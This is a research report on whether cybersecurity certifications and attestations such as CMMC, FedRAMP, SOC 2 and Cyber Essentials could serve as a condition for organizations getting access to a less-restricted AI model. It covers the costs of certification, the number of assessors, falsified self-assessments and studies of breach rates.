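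The $7 billion almost certainly includes some of the cost of controls. The department forecast that 56,689 small companies would need an outside Level 2 assessment, according to Lazarus Alliance, a compliance firm. Divided among those companies, $7 billion a year comes to about $370,000 each over the three years of a certificate, but the department put the cost of assessment and yearly affirmations at $104,670. Dividing by the SBA's count of more than 120,000 affected small businesses still gives $175,000 each.

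None of these estimates is obviously wrong. The department's estimate is the best guide to the cost of checking compliance, because it lists the hours and wages behind every step. A developer would most want to know the cost of the Level 2 controls themselves, but nobody has published an equally careful estimate of that.

### Too few assessors or too few ready companies?

When the department announced the suspension, it blamed "severe shortages in third-party assessment capacity" (quoted in Troutman Pepper Locke's *Years in the Making, Suspended in a Day*, 2026). The SBA's figure of "only about 100 approved assessors" for its 120,000 small businesses is roughly the number of assessment firms, not individual assessors. GAO's *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026) counted 92 firms and 633 certified assessors in December 2025, with another 28 firms waiting for approval. By August 2026 there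 were more than 110 firms and 1,100 assessors, according to The Cyber AB (2026).

About 2,000 contractors held certificates by then. The department had forecast that 76,598 organizations would need one, so fewer than 3% were ready for a requirement due in November.

Many people in the industry thought a shortage of assessors was slowing certification. *Pentagon Needs More CMMC Third-Party Assessors to Increase Compliance Rates* (Host, 2026) reports that experts thought the department needed thousands of assessors to cut waiting times and fees. The Cyber AB attributes the slow growth in assessor numbers partly to the government background investigation that every assessor has to pass, which takes several months. FedRAMP doesn't require this investigation for assessors who work on its low and moderate baselines.

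ISI Defense's *CMMC Bottleneck coming* (2026) puts more of the blame on the contractors. In February 2026, assessors completed 125 certifications, about 8% of the 1,496 they had capacity for. ISI says too few contractors were ready, and assessors were spending their time on advice and practice assessments instead. ISI advises contractors on compliance, so it benefits if they believe they need more preparation.

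Its capacity figure also looks too high. There were probably about 750 certified assessors in February, enough for 250 teams of three. If each team assessed one small company a week and did nothing else, they could complete about 1,000 assessments a month. Still, 125 is only an eighth of 1,000, so the number of assessors did not limit certification that month.

There would have been too few assessors later. If all 76,598 organizations renewed every three years, assessors would have to complete about 25,500 assessments a year. The 1,100 assessors available in August could complete about 17,600 if they worked in teams of three for 48 weeks a year and did no other work. Larger companies need larger teams, so the real number would be lower. The Cyber AB expected the workforce to be large enough by the end of the planned rollout in 2028. GAO found that the department had not worked out what to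 do if it wasn't.

Both explanations therefore seem right, but for different periods. Contractors put off certification while it was optional, which left assessors idle. A common deadline would then have sent thousands of contractors looking for an assessor at once. A developer could avoid this by giving applicants different deadlines. It should also be wary of waivers, the department's main answer to a shortage of assessors. GAO warned that frequent waivers could defeat the purpose of checking companies.

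### The bill for AI access

Glasswing had about 200 member organizations after its June expansion. The table shows what CMMC Level 2 certification would cost for that many organizations and for 10,000, a plausible number if most hospitals, utilities and testing firms wanted access.

| What the estimate counts | Per organization | 200 organizations | 10,000 organizations |
|---|---|---|---|
| The assessor's fee for a small company | $31,234 | $6.2 million | $312 million |
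| The whole assessment for a small company | $101,752 | $20.4 million | $1.0 billion |
| The SBA's high-end total, apparently with controls | $593,800 | $119 million | $5.9 billion |

For 200 organizations, a developer could pay the assessors itself. This would also let it choose them, so they would no longer depend on applicants for business. There would be enough assessors, since the CMMC workforce could in principle assess 200 small organizations in less than a week and 10,000 in about half a year.

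The bottom row is much harder to justify as a general requirement because it would mean spending up to $5.9 billion, partly on measures that have little to do with who can reach the model. An assessment limited to the testers' laptops, accounts and stored exploits should cost far less, though there is no good estimate of how much less.

### Certificates and model releases

Anthropic has released four versions of Mythos in seven months: Mythos Preview on April 7, Mythos 5 by mid-June, Mythos 5.1 by early October and Mythos 5.2 on November 9. An organization that started a 12-month SOC 2 observation period on the day of the first release would still have four months left. Anthropic aims to decide on applications within two days or two weeks, depending on the tier.

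This comparison makes certification look worse than it is, because a certificate isn't tied to a particular model. A company that earns one in 2027 can use it to apply for access to every version released over the next few years. Only organizations without a certificate have to wait, and they wait once, so a bank that already has a SOC 2 report has no certification delay.

Certification standards also change slowly, which is the more lasting problem. NIST published the third revision of its CUI requirements in May 2024, but CMMC still used the second when GAO reported in March 2026. After the regulations change, updating the training and exams could take up to another year. Anthropic replaced its whole admission process within six months. If it had relied on CMMC to define its security rules, it would have had to wait for the government to update CMMC or add its own requirements.

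A developer can shorten the wait by admitting an organization first and asking for the certificate later. FedRAMP does something similar for cloud providers. Once a Class A service has a federal customer, the provider has 12 months to begin moving to a higher class. For AI access, this would suit defensive work better than exploit development, because the organization would use the model before anyone had finished checking the organization's security.

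### Who would pay

The cost would burden small testing firms most. A five-person consultancy would pay about $20,000 per employee for the assessment alone, while a 500-person company would pay about $225. According to CSIS, defense contractors can recover some of the cost from the government through reimbursement or higher prices, and a few states offer grants. A testing firm would have to recover the cost from its clients, who may not care whether the firm has access to Mythos.

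Small firms can meet the standard, though. The Cyber AB says that about 80% of CMMC's assessment firms are small businesses, and they had to meet the same 110 requirements without a defense contract to charge the cost to. Not every candidate succeeded. These are security companies, so they are better prepared than most small businesses, but they are a good comparison for penetration testers.

Open-source maintainers are in a worse position because someone who looks after a widely used library may work alone and unpaid on a personal laptop, with no company to certify. The Cyber AB suggests that small contractors could work inside a secure environment run by the government or a larger contractor, and GAO lists two similar Defense Department pilots. An AI developer could likewise offer maintainers a hosted workspace that holds the model, the code and any exploits. The maintainer's laptop would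 still be a weak point, but it would have no exploits stored on it to steal.

Universities have money but are awkward to assess. EDUCAUSE, the higher education technology association, told the department that defense research often takes place in fairly open buildings, alongside teaching and with collaborators in other countries. Cummings reports that EDUCAUSE also said managing and documenting compliance often costs more than the security measures themselves. The Cyber AB found the opposite, that putting the controls in place is the greatest cost. Universities may already have many of the measures but have to document them for many separate projects. EDUCAUSE (2026) also complains that many requirements are open to "widely divergent interpretations".

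Self-assessment would save universities the cost of an assessor, but they would still have to pay for the controls. They also fear lawsuits under the False Claims Act even if they try to comply in good faith. EDUCAUSE asked for legal protection for institutions that follow published guidance and document their efforts. Developers could write similar protection into their contracts, so that an institution that made an honest mistake in an attestation would get a deadline to fix it rather than lose access immediately.

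A healthcare company in the Coalition's submission said that separating sensitive data from its clinical systems could endanger patients, and that makers of medical devices generally don't support the encryption CMMC requires. A hospital's security team could avoid much of this difficulty by using the model from a few laptops kept apart from the clinical network. But to test medical devices, the team would need some connection between the devices and those laptops.

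An American certificate could be less useful to applicants outside the United States. They can take part in CMMC, which the Cyber AB says includes people and companies from 30 countries. But a Danish power company with no Pentagon contracts would be paying for a certificate that few of its customers have reason to ask for, whereas it could show an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate to customers across Europe.

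## Checking whether the attested controls exist

A small company pays about a third as much to assess itself under CMMC as to have an outside firm do it, but the saving isn't worth it to an AI developer if the self-assessment is wrong. The best evidence on whether self-assessments are accurate comes from defense contractors, because they have had to promise the same controls for years and government inspectors have checked some of them. Many lacked basic measures that their contracts required. It is much less clear how many falsely claimed to have them.

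### What inspectors found at defense contractors

The most detailed check is the DoD Office of Inspector General's *Audit of Protection of DoD Controlled Unclassified Information on Contractor-Owned Networks* (2019). The auditors picked 26 of the 12,075 contractors with contracts worth at least $1 million. They dropped 17 because the contract had expired, involved no CUI, or kept the CUI on government systems. After adding one company from an earlier audit, they reported on the security controls of nine contractors:

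- Seven allowed weak passwords.
- Six did not fix known flaws in time.
- Six did not protect CUI on removable media such as USB drives.
- Three did not generate or review logs of activity on their systems.

The audit gives inconsistent figures for multi-factor authentication. In its summary, seven contractors failed to enforce it, but in its text all nine failed, since two didn't use it and the other seven hadn't put it on every workstation.

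Some contractors had reasons for not using multi-factor authentication. One company's administrator called it a financial hardship for small businesses, and another company thought it was unnecessary because its building was physically secure. These don't sound like people committing fraud, and they might have signed a vague statement about "appropriate login controls" in good faith. A third company turned on multi-factor authentication during the audit and sent a screenshot of the settings as proof, so at least some of this evidence is very easy to provide.

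A sample of nine companies not chosen at random can't show how common the problem is. A larger sample comes from the Defense Industrial Base Cybersecurity Assessment Center (DIBCAC), the government team that inspects contractors. Its director said three-quarters of the 220 contractors it assessed over three years had failed to implement baseline controls and had to sign agreements to fix them, according to README's *Thousands of Pentagon contractors could buckle under cybersecurity push*. This is stronger evidence, but "failed" could mean three missing controls or eighty. The rate also may not hold for other contractors unless DIBCAC chose the 220 at random.

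The DoD Office of Inspector General issued five audit reports between 2018 and 2023 about contractors' inconsistent implementation of these requirements. The Defense Department also fell short on its own systems, where GAO put implementation of the 110 requirements at 70% to 79% in January 2022.

### How far self-reported scores can be trusted

A contractor that fails an inspection may have honestly reported a low score. The contractors in the 2019 audit had agreed to the requirements in their contracts, but the department had no standard scoring method yet. It released the first version that November, according to slides by DIBCAC (2020).

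The most useful evidence for an AI developer would be a comparison of self-reported and verified scores for the same companies. The Defense Department does not appear to have published one, so the best substitutes are surveys by companies that sell compliance services.

In one of these, by the consulting firm CyberSheath, the average self-assessed score rose from −25 in 2022 to +51 in 2026, Cybersecurity Dive reports. From 2024 to 2026, the share of contractors with high confidence in their assessments fell from 94% to 65%. The approach of outside assessments could have caused both changes, by leading companies to fix more problems and to look harder for the remaining ones. An average of 51 is also well below the 88 needed for even conditional CMMC status, so many contractors were at least telling a survey firm that they fell short.

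The same survey covered 302 contractors. Of those that had been through an outside assessment, 63% said they passed on the first attempt, according to MeriTalk. The other 37% or so had presumably thought they were ready, and nearly all of the assessed companies had prepared with an outside adviser or service provider. I would treat the 37% as the closest available estimate of how often a serious self-assessment is too generous, though it is rough because the companies reported their own results and some may have failed by a single requirement.

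Another vendor's survey suggests that contractors' confidence alone is weak evidence. MeriTalk reports that 96% of the contractors surveyed were confident their self-reported score would hold up under review, but only 60% had a current score on file with the department. At least 36% were therefore confident without having a current score on file.

### MORSECORP's score of 104

The clearest case of a false score is MORSECORP, a defense contractor in Massachusetts. The Department of Justice's *Defense Contractor MORSECORP Inc. Agrees to Pay $4.6 Million* lists facts that the company admitted, and Foley & Lardner's *Latest FCA Cybersecurity Settlement Shows Enforcement Remains a Priority Under Trump Administration* identifies the whistleblower. Together they give this sequence:

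- **January 2021:** MORSECORP reports a score of 104 out of 110.
- **July 2022:** A consultant tells the company that its score is actually −142.
- **January 2023:** Kevin Berich, its head of security, files a lawsuit.
- **March 2023:** The government serves a subpoena.
- **June 2023:** MORSECORP corrects its score.
- **March 2025:** The Justice Department announces the $4.6 million settlement.

A score of 104 means the company lost six points, perhaps for six minor gaps, while a score of −142 means it lost 252 of a possible 313. Missing every requirement worth less than five points, and losing the maximum on the two with variable values, would account for only 103 of those 252 points. The other 149 must come from the 42 requirements that are always worth five points, so on the consultant's count, MORSECORP missed at least 30 of them.

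Prosecutors pursue extreme cases, so this one doesn't show how often contractors misreport. But it shows that a company can report a nearly perfect score while missing most of the important controls. It also shows why an access rule needs to require companies to correct old statements. MORSECORP left the wrong score in place for 11 months after the consultant's warning, and Crowell & Moring's *For Better or MORSE* (2025) calls the settlement the first based on a failure to update a score after a lower outside assessment.

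### Why the False Claims Act doesn't protect AI developers

The False Claims Act makes companies liable for knowingly submitting false claims for government money. MORSECORP billed the Army and Air Force under contracts that required certain security controls. The government alleged that those bills were false claims because the company knew it hadn't met the requirements.

The law also pays people to report such cases. A private citizen can file a sealed complaint on the government's behalf and receive 15% to 30% of any recovery, according to the Whistleblower Law Collaborative, which represented the whistleblower in this case. Berich's share was $851,000, or 18.5%. The reward is useful because the people who know which controls are missing usually work for the company and would otherwise have little to gain by reporting them.

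Enforcement is still rare. MORSECORP's settlement was the ninth under a cyber-fraud initiative that the Justice Department announced in 2021, and the two largest were $11 million each, according to Arnold & Porter's *DOJ’s Civil-Cyber Fraud Initiative Strikes Again* (2025). Tens of thousands of contractors handle CUI, so one with a false score could reasonably expect to get away with it unless an insider reported it.

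A lie told only to an AI developer is mainly a breach of contract. The developer can respond by ending access and perhaps demanding an indemnity. Ordinary fraud law might also apply, but the developer would have to discover the lie and prove it. An employee who reported the lie would not get a share of any money recovered.

A developer can recover some of the deterrent. If the applicant is a defense contractor, the developer can ask for a copy of the CMMC status it filed with the government, because a false filing already risks liability under the Act. For other applicants, the developer could offer its own rewards to the applicants' employees who report false attestations, like a bug bounty.

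### Assessors whose clients pay them

A company's IT staff grade their own work when they assess its security controls. Outside assessors don't, but they depend on their clients for business, and a firm known for failing clients may attract fewer of them.

The best-documented dispute is about Microsoft's Government Community Cloud High (GCC High), a set of office services for sensitive government data. The investigative news organization ProPublica based its March 2026 account of it on internal FedRAMP records and interviews with seven current and former government employees and contractors.

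An outside assessor and the Justice Department had both reviewed Microsoft's GCC High before it reached FedRAMP in April 2020. FedRAMP asked Microsoft for diagrams showing where the service encrypts data as it moves between servers. Its reviewers never got the detail they wanted, even for email alone, and FedRAMP ended the process in October 2023 after 480 hours of review. A new team tried again in 2024, worked through two of the many services, and reported a "lack of confidence in assessing the system's overall security posture". FedRAMP approved GCC High anyway that December, largely because agencies were already using it, and attached a report warning of unknown risks.

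A former reviewer told ProPublica that Coalfire and Kratos, the two assessment firms Microsoft had hired, privately admitted that they couldn't get the information they needed to do a proper assessment. Kratos denies that it would sign off on a product it couldn't fully vet, and says Microsoft submitted all the required diagrams. Coalfire declined to respond. Microsoft says it provided comprehensive documentation and knows of no private warnings. Its liaison to FedRAMP complained that there was no standard for the diagrams. The General Services Administration, which houses FedRAMP, denies that being paid by the company under review creates an inherent conflict of interest for auditors who meet professional standards.

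The dispute is about whether anyone had enough evidence to tell if GCC High was secure, and none of this proves that it was insecure. If the former reviewer is right, the assessors' most useful finding was missing from their official assessment. A developer that saw only "FedRAMP certified" would also miss FedRAMP's written warnings, so it should ask for the full package.

An honest assessor can also be deceived. ProPublica reports that the Justice Department has charged a former Accenture employee with hiding a cloud platform's deficiencies from assessors and telling others to conceal its true state during demonstrations. The former employee has pleaded not guilty. The department did not charge Accenture, which says it brought the matter to the government itself.

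A 2025 inspector general audit found that the Defense Department had not effectively carried out its procedures for checking CMMC assessment firms' eligibility before authorizing them, according to Reuters' *DoD audit flags weaknesses in cybersecurity certification vetting, heightening compliance risks* (2026). This weakens the assurance that accreditation is supposed to give, though it doesn't mean the firms did poor work.

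Even a careful and independent assessor can miss rare faults by checking only a sample. Suppose 3 of a company's 400 accounts have no hardware key. An assessor who picks 25 accounts at random has an 82% chance of missing all three. If 40 accounts had no key, the chance of missing them all would be about 7%. Sampling is therefore a good way to find out whether a company generally follows its own rules, but it can easily miss a single unprotected account, which is all a thief needs. For login settings, it makes more sense to have software check every account.

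### The allegations against Delve

Delve is a startup that sells software for automating compliance work. In March 2026 an anonymous group accused it of fabricating evidence for SOC 2 and ISO 27001 and sending customers to audit firms that rubber-stamped the reports, according to IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026). DeepDelver, in *Delve*, also alleges that the company hosted public "trust pages" listing security measures that nobody had implemented. Delve has disputed the allegations.

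The accusers describe themselves as former customers and rely on leaked documents. They say that 493 of the 494 SOC 2 reports they examined were nearly identical, according to Corporate Compliance Insights. Identical text about systems, staff changes and test results would be hard to explain innocently, because hundreds of companies are very unlikely to have the same ones. Matches elsewhere could be innocent, since auditors use a lot of standard wording and customers of one software company may well adopt the same policies.

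IANS warns that companies relying on flawed certificates may bear the liability. An AI developer would be in a similar position if it admitted an organization based on a worthless report, because its model would be exposed.

### What a reviewer can check cheaply

A reviewer can rule out many bad certificates without repeating the assessment:

| Check | What to do | What it can expose |
|---|---|---|
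| Issuer's register | Find the entry in FedRAMP's Marketplace, or confirm an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate with the body that issued it. For SOC 2, contact the audit firm using details found independently. | A forged or withdrawn certificate |
| Assessor | Confirm that the firm has the license or accreditation it claims. | A firm with no authority to issue the finding |
| Legal name | Compare the certificate with the applicant's business registration. | A certificate that belongs to a parent or sister company |
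| Scope statement | List the devices and accounts that will reach the model, and look for each one in the scope. | A genuine certificate for a different system |
| Date | Check the expiry date or, for SOC 2 Type II, the period the auditor tested. | Old evidence, or a Type I report presented as Type II |
| Auditor's exceptions | Read the test results as well as the opinion. | Controls that exist on paper but failed in practice |

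According to GAO, the Cyber AB runs a public marketplace where a reviewer can look up CMMC assessment firms and other professionals. Finding a firm there doesn't confirm that a particular contractor passed an assessment.

The auditor's exceptions are probably the most neglected item on the list. Suppose an auditor samples 25 former employees and finds that two kept their accounts for ten days after leaving. The overall opinion might still be favorable, because the auditor judges the controls as a whole. But a developer should want to know whether either account could have been used to access its model.

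A rubber-stamped report could pass most of these checks, since it might have the right name, date and scope and come from a licensed firm. A developer that receives hundreds of reports can also compare their text automatically to look for suspiciously similar test results, which a customer reading one report can't do.

The developer can also test a few controls itself. On a video call, the reviewer could choose an account and ask the applicant to try logging in with only a password. This takes a few minutes and is harder to stage than a screenshot, especially if the reviewer picks the account at the last moment. Background checks are harder to verify this way because the records are private, so the developer still has to rely on a signature or an outside assessor. Since it can make only a limited number of requests for outside evidence, it should save them for controls it can't test directly.

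## Whether certified organizations are compromised less often

Even if an applicant has every control listed in its certificate, the developer still needs to know how much those controls reduce the chance that someone steals the applicant's access. Certified organizations are probably compromised less often than uncertified ones, but it is unclear how much of the difference comes from certification. The most quoted figures compare groups that also differ in size, caution and readiness to report a breach. Research on single controls, such as multi-factor authentication, is more useful.

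### Insurance claims under Cyber Essentials

Cyber Essentials is a UK government scheme built on five basic controls: firewalls, secure settings, limits on user accounts, protection against malware and prompt security updates. At the basic level, an organization assesses itself and an outside body reviews its answers. At the higher level, Cyber Essentials Plus, an assessor also tests a sample of the organization's systems. Certificates last one year.

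The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), a government agency that helps run Cyber Essentials, reports that certified organizations are 92% less likely to make a claim on cyber insurance. The NCSC says the data came from the provider of the free insurance that organizations get with certification. Cybersecurity minister Feryal Clark cited the figure as proof that the scheme works in a 2024 speech, *Cyber Essentials 10 years on*.

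It's hard to tell who the uncertified organizations were, so a developer can't assume that certification itself prevented 92% of compromises, or that requiring it would be nearly enough. Pye Tait Consulting's *Cyber Essentials Scheme Impact Evaluation* (2024), which gives an earlier figure of 80% from 2022 claims, describes the uncertified organizations as having the same insurance policy without the certificate. If this is the policy that comes free with the certificate, organizations that had the policy but weren't certified may be few or unusual.

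The number of claims also matters, but Pye Tait Consulting gives only the percentage. If, hypothetically, 100 uncertified policyholders made one claim and 25,000 certified ones made 20, the rates would be 1% and 0.08%. That 92% reduction would depend entirely on one claim in the smaller group.

The free policy covers only UK organizations with an annual turnover below £20 million, and it pays at most £25,000. The 92% figure may therefore be relevant to a small testing firm, but it is weak evidence about a bank. Insurance claims are also a poor measure of what an AI developer fears. An employer might have no loss to claim for if someone copied an employee's login and quietly used a less-restricted model.

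The government commissioned Pye Tait Consulting to evaluate the whole scheme, but the evaluators did not try to count successful attacks, because attacks can be infrequent and organizations are reluctant to disclose them. Instead they surveyed 606 current or former certificate holders and 516 organizations that had never been certified. Of the current and former holders, 82% were confident that the controls protected them against common threats. The organizations that had never been certified were about as confident in their own security, which the evaluators attributed to likely overconfidence. Of the organizations that used the scheme to manage their suppliers' security, 8% had noticed fewer incidents since they began doing so, 35% had not, and 57% couldn't tell.

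Pye Tait Consulting also cites research in which the five controls mitigated 99% of vulnerabilities that attackers could reach from the internet. Woods and Seymour (2024) explain in *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* that this does not mean the controls stop 99% of attacks. The researchers imagined four company networks, drew 200 known vulnerabilities at random, and judged whether the controls would deal with the 137 that applied. They assumed that the companies installed updates on time, which real companies often fail to do. Real attackers also use the small share of vulnerabilities that gives them the best return for their effort, rather than picking at random.

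### HITRUST's breach rate

HITRUST, an American organization, writes a security standard and issues certificates against it. According to its *Trust Report 2026* (2026), 99.62% of certified environments (the systems inside an assessment boundary) reported no breach in 2025. HITRUST requires certificate holders to report breaches, has assessors ask about them a year into its most thorough certification, and searches public sources for unreported ones.

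HITRUST contrasts its rate of 0.38% with surveys in which 40% or more of companies had suffered a breach. The comparison is unfair in two ways. One of the surveys counts any British business that experienced "a security breach or attack", so a failed attack could count. The surveys also cover whole companies, while HITRUST counts only breaches inside the certified environment.

The second difference alone could produce a very low rate. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 4% of companies suffer a breach each year, a typical certified environment contains a tenth of the company's systems, and breaches strike those systems at random. About 0.4% of certified environments would then have a breach each year even if certification did nothing to prevent breaches, which is almost exactly the rate HITRUST reports.

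HITRUST also says 0.56% of certified environments reported a breach "over the prior four years". This looks like an annual average, because HITRUST's four annual rates (0.64%, 0.64%, 0.59% and 0.38%) average 0.56%. If so, an environment that stayed certified for all four years had about a 2.2% chance of a reported breach.

According to HITRUST's own check, none of the 50 largest healthcare breaches that US authorities listed in 2025 occurred in a HITRUST-certified environment. How impressive this is depends on the share of patient records held in such environments. If they held only 2%, the result would be unsurprising.

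HITRUST has an interest in a low breach rate, and so do its customers, since a reported breach could embarrass them. Still, most schemes can't calculate a rate because nobody collects their assessment results in one place. An AI developer could get better evidence than HITRUST by requiring approved organizations to report any compromise of their access to the model, wherever in the company it began, and then comparing certified organizations with uncertified ones.

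### Why the two groups are hard to compare

The most familiar problem is that careful organizations are more likely to seek certification. Fewer than 1% of eligible British organizations held a Cyber Essentials certificate in February 2024, according to The Record, so the certified ones are hardly typical. Woods and Seymour describe an example of this bias. Among victims of ransomware (software that locks up a company's data until it pays), 69% of those with multi-factor authentication paid the ransom, compared with 81% of those without it. A second login step doesn't help anyone restore a locked server, so the organizations that used it were probably better prepared in general, for instance because they kept good backups.

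Other biases make certification look worse than it is. Large organizations have more systems to attack and are more likely to have certificates. In Ipsos's *Cyber security longitudinal survey* (2026), a study for the British government, 24% of large businesses said they followed ISO/IEC 27001, compared with 16% of medium-sized ones. Very large businesses were also more likely than medium-sized ones to report an incident other than phishing (74% compared with 62%). Someone who compared businesses with and without ISO/IEC 27001 but ignored size might conclude that the standard makes incidents more likely.

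Breaches can also cause organizations to improve their security. Ipsos interviewed the same organizations more than once and looked at which gained or lost the full set of five Cyber Essentials controls. Among organizations that had suffered a harmful incident before the first interview, 2.5 gained the full set for every one that lost it. Among those with no incident, the ratio was 1.1. A snapshot taken afterwards would show many organizations with good controls and a recent breach, but not that the breach came first. Ipsos found no such difference for certificates and other formal standards, so this bias may be weaker for them.

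Finally, an organization has to notice a breach before it can report one. A company with detailed logs may find an intruder that a careless company would miss, and then have the worse record. Even when a company announces a breach, outsiders usually can't tell whether it began inside an assessment boundary unless the notice gives details of how the attacker got in. Only 24% of American breach notices in the first half of 2026 did, according to ITRC's *Malicious Insiders Surge as H1 2026 Data Compromises Set Pace* (2026).

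A simple comparison could overstate or understate the effect of certification because it has biases in both directions. A better study might compare organizations that got certified because government contracts required it with similar ones whose contracts had no such requirement, which would remove much of the difference in caution. In Pye Tait Consulting's survey, 35% of Cyber Essentials users said such a requirement was the main reason they first got certified.

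In the Ipsos interviews, a past incident was an unexpectedly strong predictor of another. Of the organizations with a harmful incident before the first interview, 57% reported another by the second. The figure was 16% for those that had reported no incident. "Harmful" here includes minor effects such as extra work for staff, and some organizations are simply better at noticing incidents. But the ratio, about 3.6 to 1, is larger than the ratios insurers find for most single controls. Applicants for access should probably have to report past compromises and what they changed afterwards. They shouldn't be rejected automatically for having been compromised, because that would reward organizations that don't look for compromises.

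### Research on hospitals and ISO/IEC 27001

Hospitals are easier to study than most organizations because American law makes them report large breaches of patient data. Kwon and Johnson (2013), in *Health-Care Security Strategies for Data Protection and Regulatory Compliance*, used data from 243 hospitals and tried to separate the effect of compliance on breaches from the effect of breaches on compliance. Compliance significantly improved actual security in hospitals with immature security operations but had no effect in those with mature ones.

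The study is old, and it measured how compliant hospitals believed they were rather than whether they held a certificate. But the result makes sense. A rule that requires hospitals to review old accounts will uncover some at a hospital that has never checked, but will only add paperwork at one that already checks every month. If the same is true of AI customers, certification would improve security most at ordinary organizations that want help with defense, and least at expert penetration testing firms, which ask for the most dangerous access.

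Angst, Block and colleagues (2017) distinguished between hospitals that adopt security practices substantively and those that adopt them symbolically, to look respectable. They expected security spending to prevent more breaches in the first group. According to Campus Safety's *Study* (2018), their analysis of 938 breaches found that hospitals with more security systems did not have fewer breaches, and that institutional factors mattered most. Size may explain part of this. The HIPAA Journal's *Large Hospitals and Teaching-Focused Hospitals Face Greater Risk of Data Breaches* reports that large and teaching hospitals face a greater risk of breaches, and they presumably also buy more security systems.

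Most research on ISO/IEC 27001 measures something other than how often certified organizations are compromised. *The effect of information security certification announcements on the market value* examined 111 announcements by companies that had earned the certificate and found that their share prices rose, but investors may have been expecting more customers rather than fewer breaches. *A systematic review of voluntary cybersecurity standards* (2025) ranks standards by how much academics have studied them, which does not show how well they work.

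Nobody appears to have published a comparison of compromise rates between organizations with and without FedRAMP or CMMC certification. The Defense Department could probably produce one for CMMC, since contractors have to report cyber incidents to it and it knows which of them hold certificates. If 2% of contractors without a certificate suffered a compromise each year and certification halved the rate, the roughly 2,000 certified contractors would have about 20 compromises a year instead of 40. A gap that large would be unlikely to arise by chance. But contractors who got certified early were probably more careful to begin with, and the department would have to adjust for that.

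### The theft of US officials' email from Microsoft

In May 2023, a hacking group linked to China began reading US officials' email in Microsoft's Exchange Online, a cloud service that federal agencies used under a FedRAMP authorization. The group had obtained a signing key, which Microsoft used to create the digital passes that prove a user has logged in. The key let the hackers forge passes to other people's mailboxes.

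The Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel that investigated major incidents, reported in 2024 that the hackers had accessed the mailboxes of 22 organizations and more than 500 people, including Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo. They had downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. The board called the intrusion preventable and Microsoft's security culture "inadequate".

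Microsoft created the key in 2016 for consumer accounts. It stopped replacing such keys in 2021, after a manual replacement caused a major outage, so the old key still worked. Because of a separate flaw, Exchange Online accepted a consumer key for government mailboxes. Microsoft could not establish how the hackers got the key.

An assessor examining a government email service might reasonably have treated the consumer login system as outside the assessment. Whether or not that happened here, the case shows that attackers can reach a certified system through one that looks unrelated. For AI access, the equivalent might be an old company login server that nobody considers part of the testing team's setup but that can still create accounts for it.

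The State Department discovered the theft through an alert its staff had built using detailed mailbox logs, which Microsoft at the time included only in a more expensive license. An agency with the cheaper license could have had the same intruder and still appeared never to have been compromised.

A single breach like this one doesn't prove that FedRAMP doesn't work, because certified services could still have fewer breaches than uncertified ones. If each of FedRAMP's 559 certified services had a 1% chance of a serious breach every year, there would be about five or six such breaches a year on average, even if the rate for similar uncertified services were 2% or 10%. The Microsoft breach is better evidence about which weaknesses assessors can miss. The board used it that way when it recommended that FedRAMP periodically re-examine older authorizations.

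Defenders of certification make the same mistake in reverse. PECB, a certification company, argues for certification in *No ISO 27001 certified companies among largest data breaches 2014 2015*, which also reports that only about 24,000 companies worldwide held the certificate in 2014. Suppose 5% of the companies big enough to suffer a famous breach were certified, and certification had no effect. A list of 20 such breaches would still have about a 36% chance of including no certified company. Pandey's thesis, which compares certified and uncertified organizations among 40 major breaches, has a similar problem. Because all of the organizations were breached, the comparison can suggest which controls failed, but not how often certified organizations avoid a breach.

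### Single controls with the best evidence

Insurers have a financial reason to learn which controls work, and they see claims that never become public. *Using data to prioritize cybersecurity investments*, by the insurance broker Marsh McLennan, matched organizations' answers to a security questionnaire with claims and other reported incidents from November 2020 to November 2021. For each control, the study divided the incident rate among organizations without the control by the rate among those with it, so a ratio of 2 means that organizations without the control had incidents at twice the rate.

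The highest ratio, 5.58, was for software that enforces secure settings on a company's systems and restores them if someone changes them. This is a form of *hardening*, which removes weak settings and unnecessary ways in. But 96% of the organizations did this, so the ratio depends on the few that did not. For example, if 5% of 1,000 organizations had an incident, the ratio would depend on about nine incidents among the 40 that did not do this. The organizations that did not were probably behind on many other security measures too.

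The ratios for updates show the same problem. Organizations that aimed to fix *high-severity* flaws within a week had a ratio of 2.19, while those that aimed to fix *critical* flaws within a week had a ratio of only 1.57, even though fixing critical flaws quickly should matter more because they are worse. Only 24% of organizations met the high-severity target, compared with 53% for critical flaws, and the 24% were probably the best-run organizations overall. Marsh McLennan tested each control separately, so its ratios can't show whether a control is useful or just a sign of good management.

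Woods and Seymour avoid some of this by reviewing 18 studies, 11 of them from industry, and looking for controls that rank highly in many of them. Reducing the number of systems that attackers can reach ranked first, and fast updates ranked second. They also report that policyholders of Coalition, a cyber insurer, were 3.69 times as likely to make a claim if they used software that its maker no longer updated. Woods and Seymour are both affiliated with Coalition, which has an interest in the subject but also some of the best data.

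Multi-factor authentication has the most puzzling results. In a Microsoft study of business accounts, it cut the risk of compromise by 99%. In a study of Google accounts, checks using the owner's device stopped 94% of attacks that began with phishing and 76% of attacks aimed at a particular person. But among the eleven controls that Marsh McLennan tested, multi-factor authentication was associated with the smallest reduction in claims. Requiring it for remote logins had a ratio of 1.25. Requiring it for administrators had a ratio of 0.85, meaning that organizations with this requirement had slightly more incidents. Organizations that required it for remote logins, administrators and their most sensitive systems did better, with a combined ratio of 1.44.

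These findings are compatible because a company can protect 399 accounts and still lose money through the 400th, or through an unpatched server that requires no login. For AI access, the studies of accounts are more relevant, because the developer mainly wants to stop a stranger from using an approved account. The developer should therefore rank multi-factor authentication first among security controls, even though an insurer might rank it near the bottom.

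The table gives a short list for the accounts and devices that can reach a less-restricted model.

| Control | Best evidence | What to require |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-factor authentication that resists phishing | 99% fewer compromises in the Microsoft study. Marsh's *Incident response planning emerges as a key cybersecurity control* links the phishing-resistant kind to a breach likelihood 9% lower than other kinds | Every account, including those of administrators and contractors |
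| Fast updates | Second most effective in the review by Woods and Seymour; ratio of 3.69 for unsupported software | Serious flaws fixed within a week, and no unsupported software |
| Hardened settings and few exposed systems | Most effective in the same review; ratio of 5.58 in the data from Marsh McLennan | Settings that staff can't weaken, and no unnecessary services open to the internet |
| Software that watches devices for signs of attack | Ratio of 2.23 in the same data; breach likelihood about 10% lower for each additional 25% of computers covered, according to Marsh | Every laptop and server that can reach the model |

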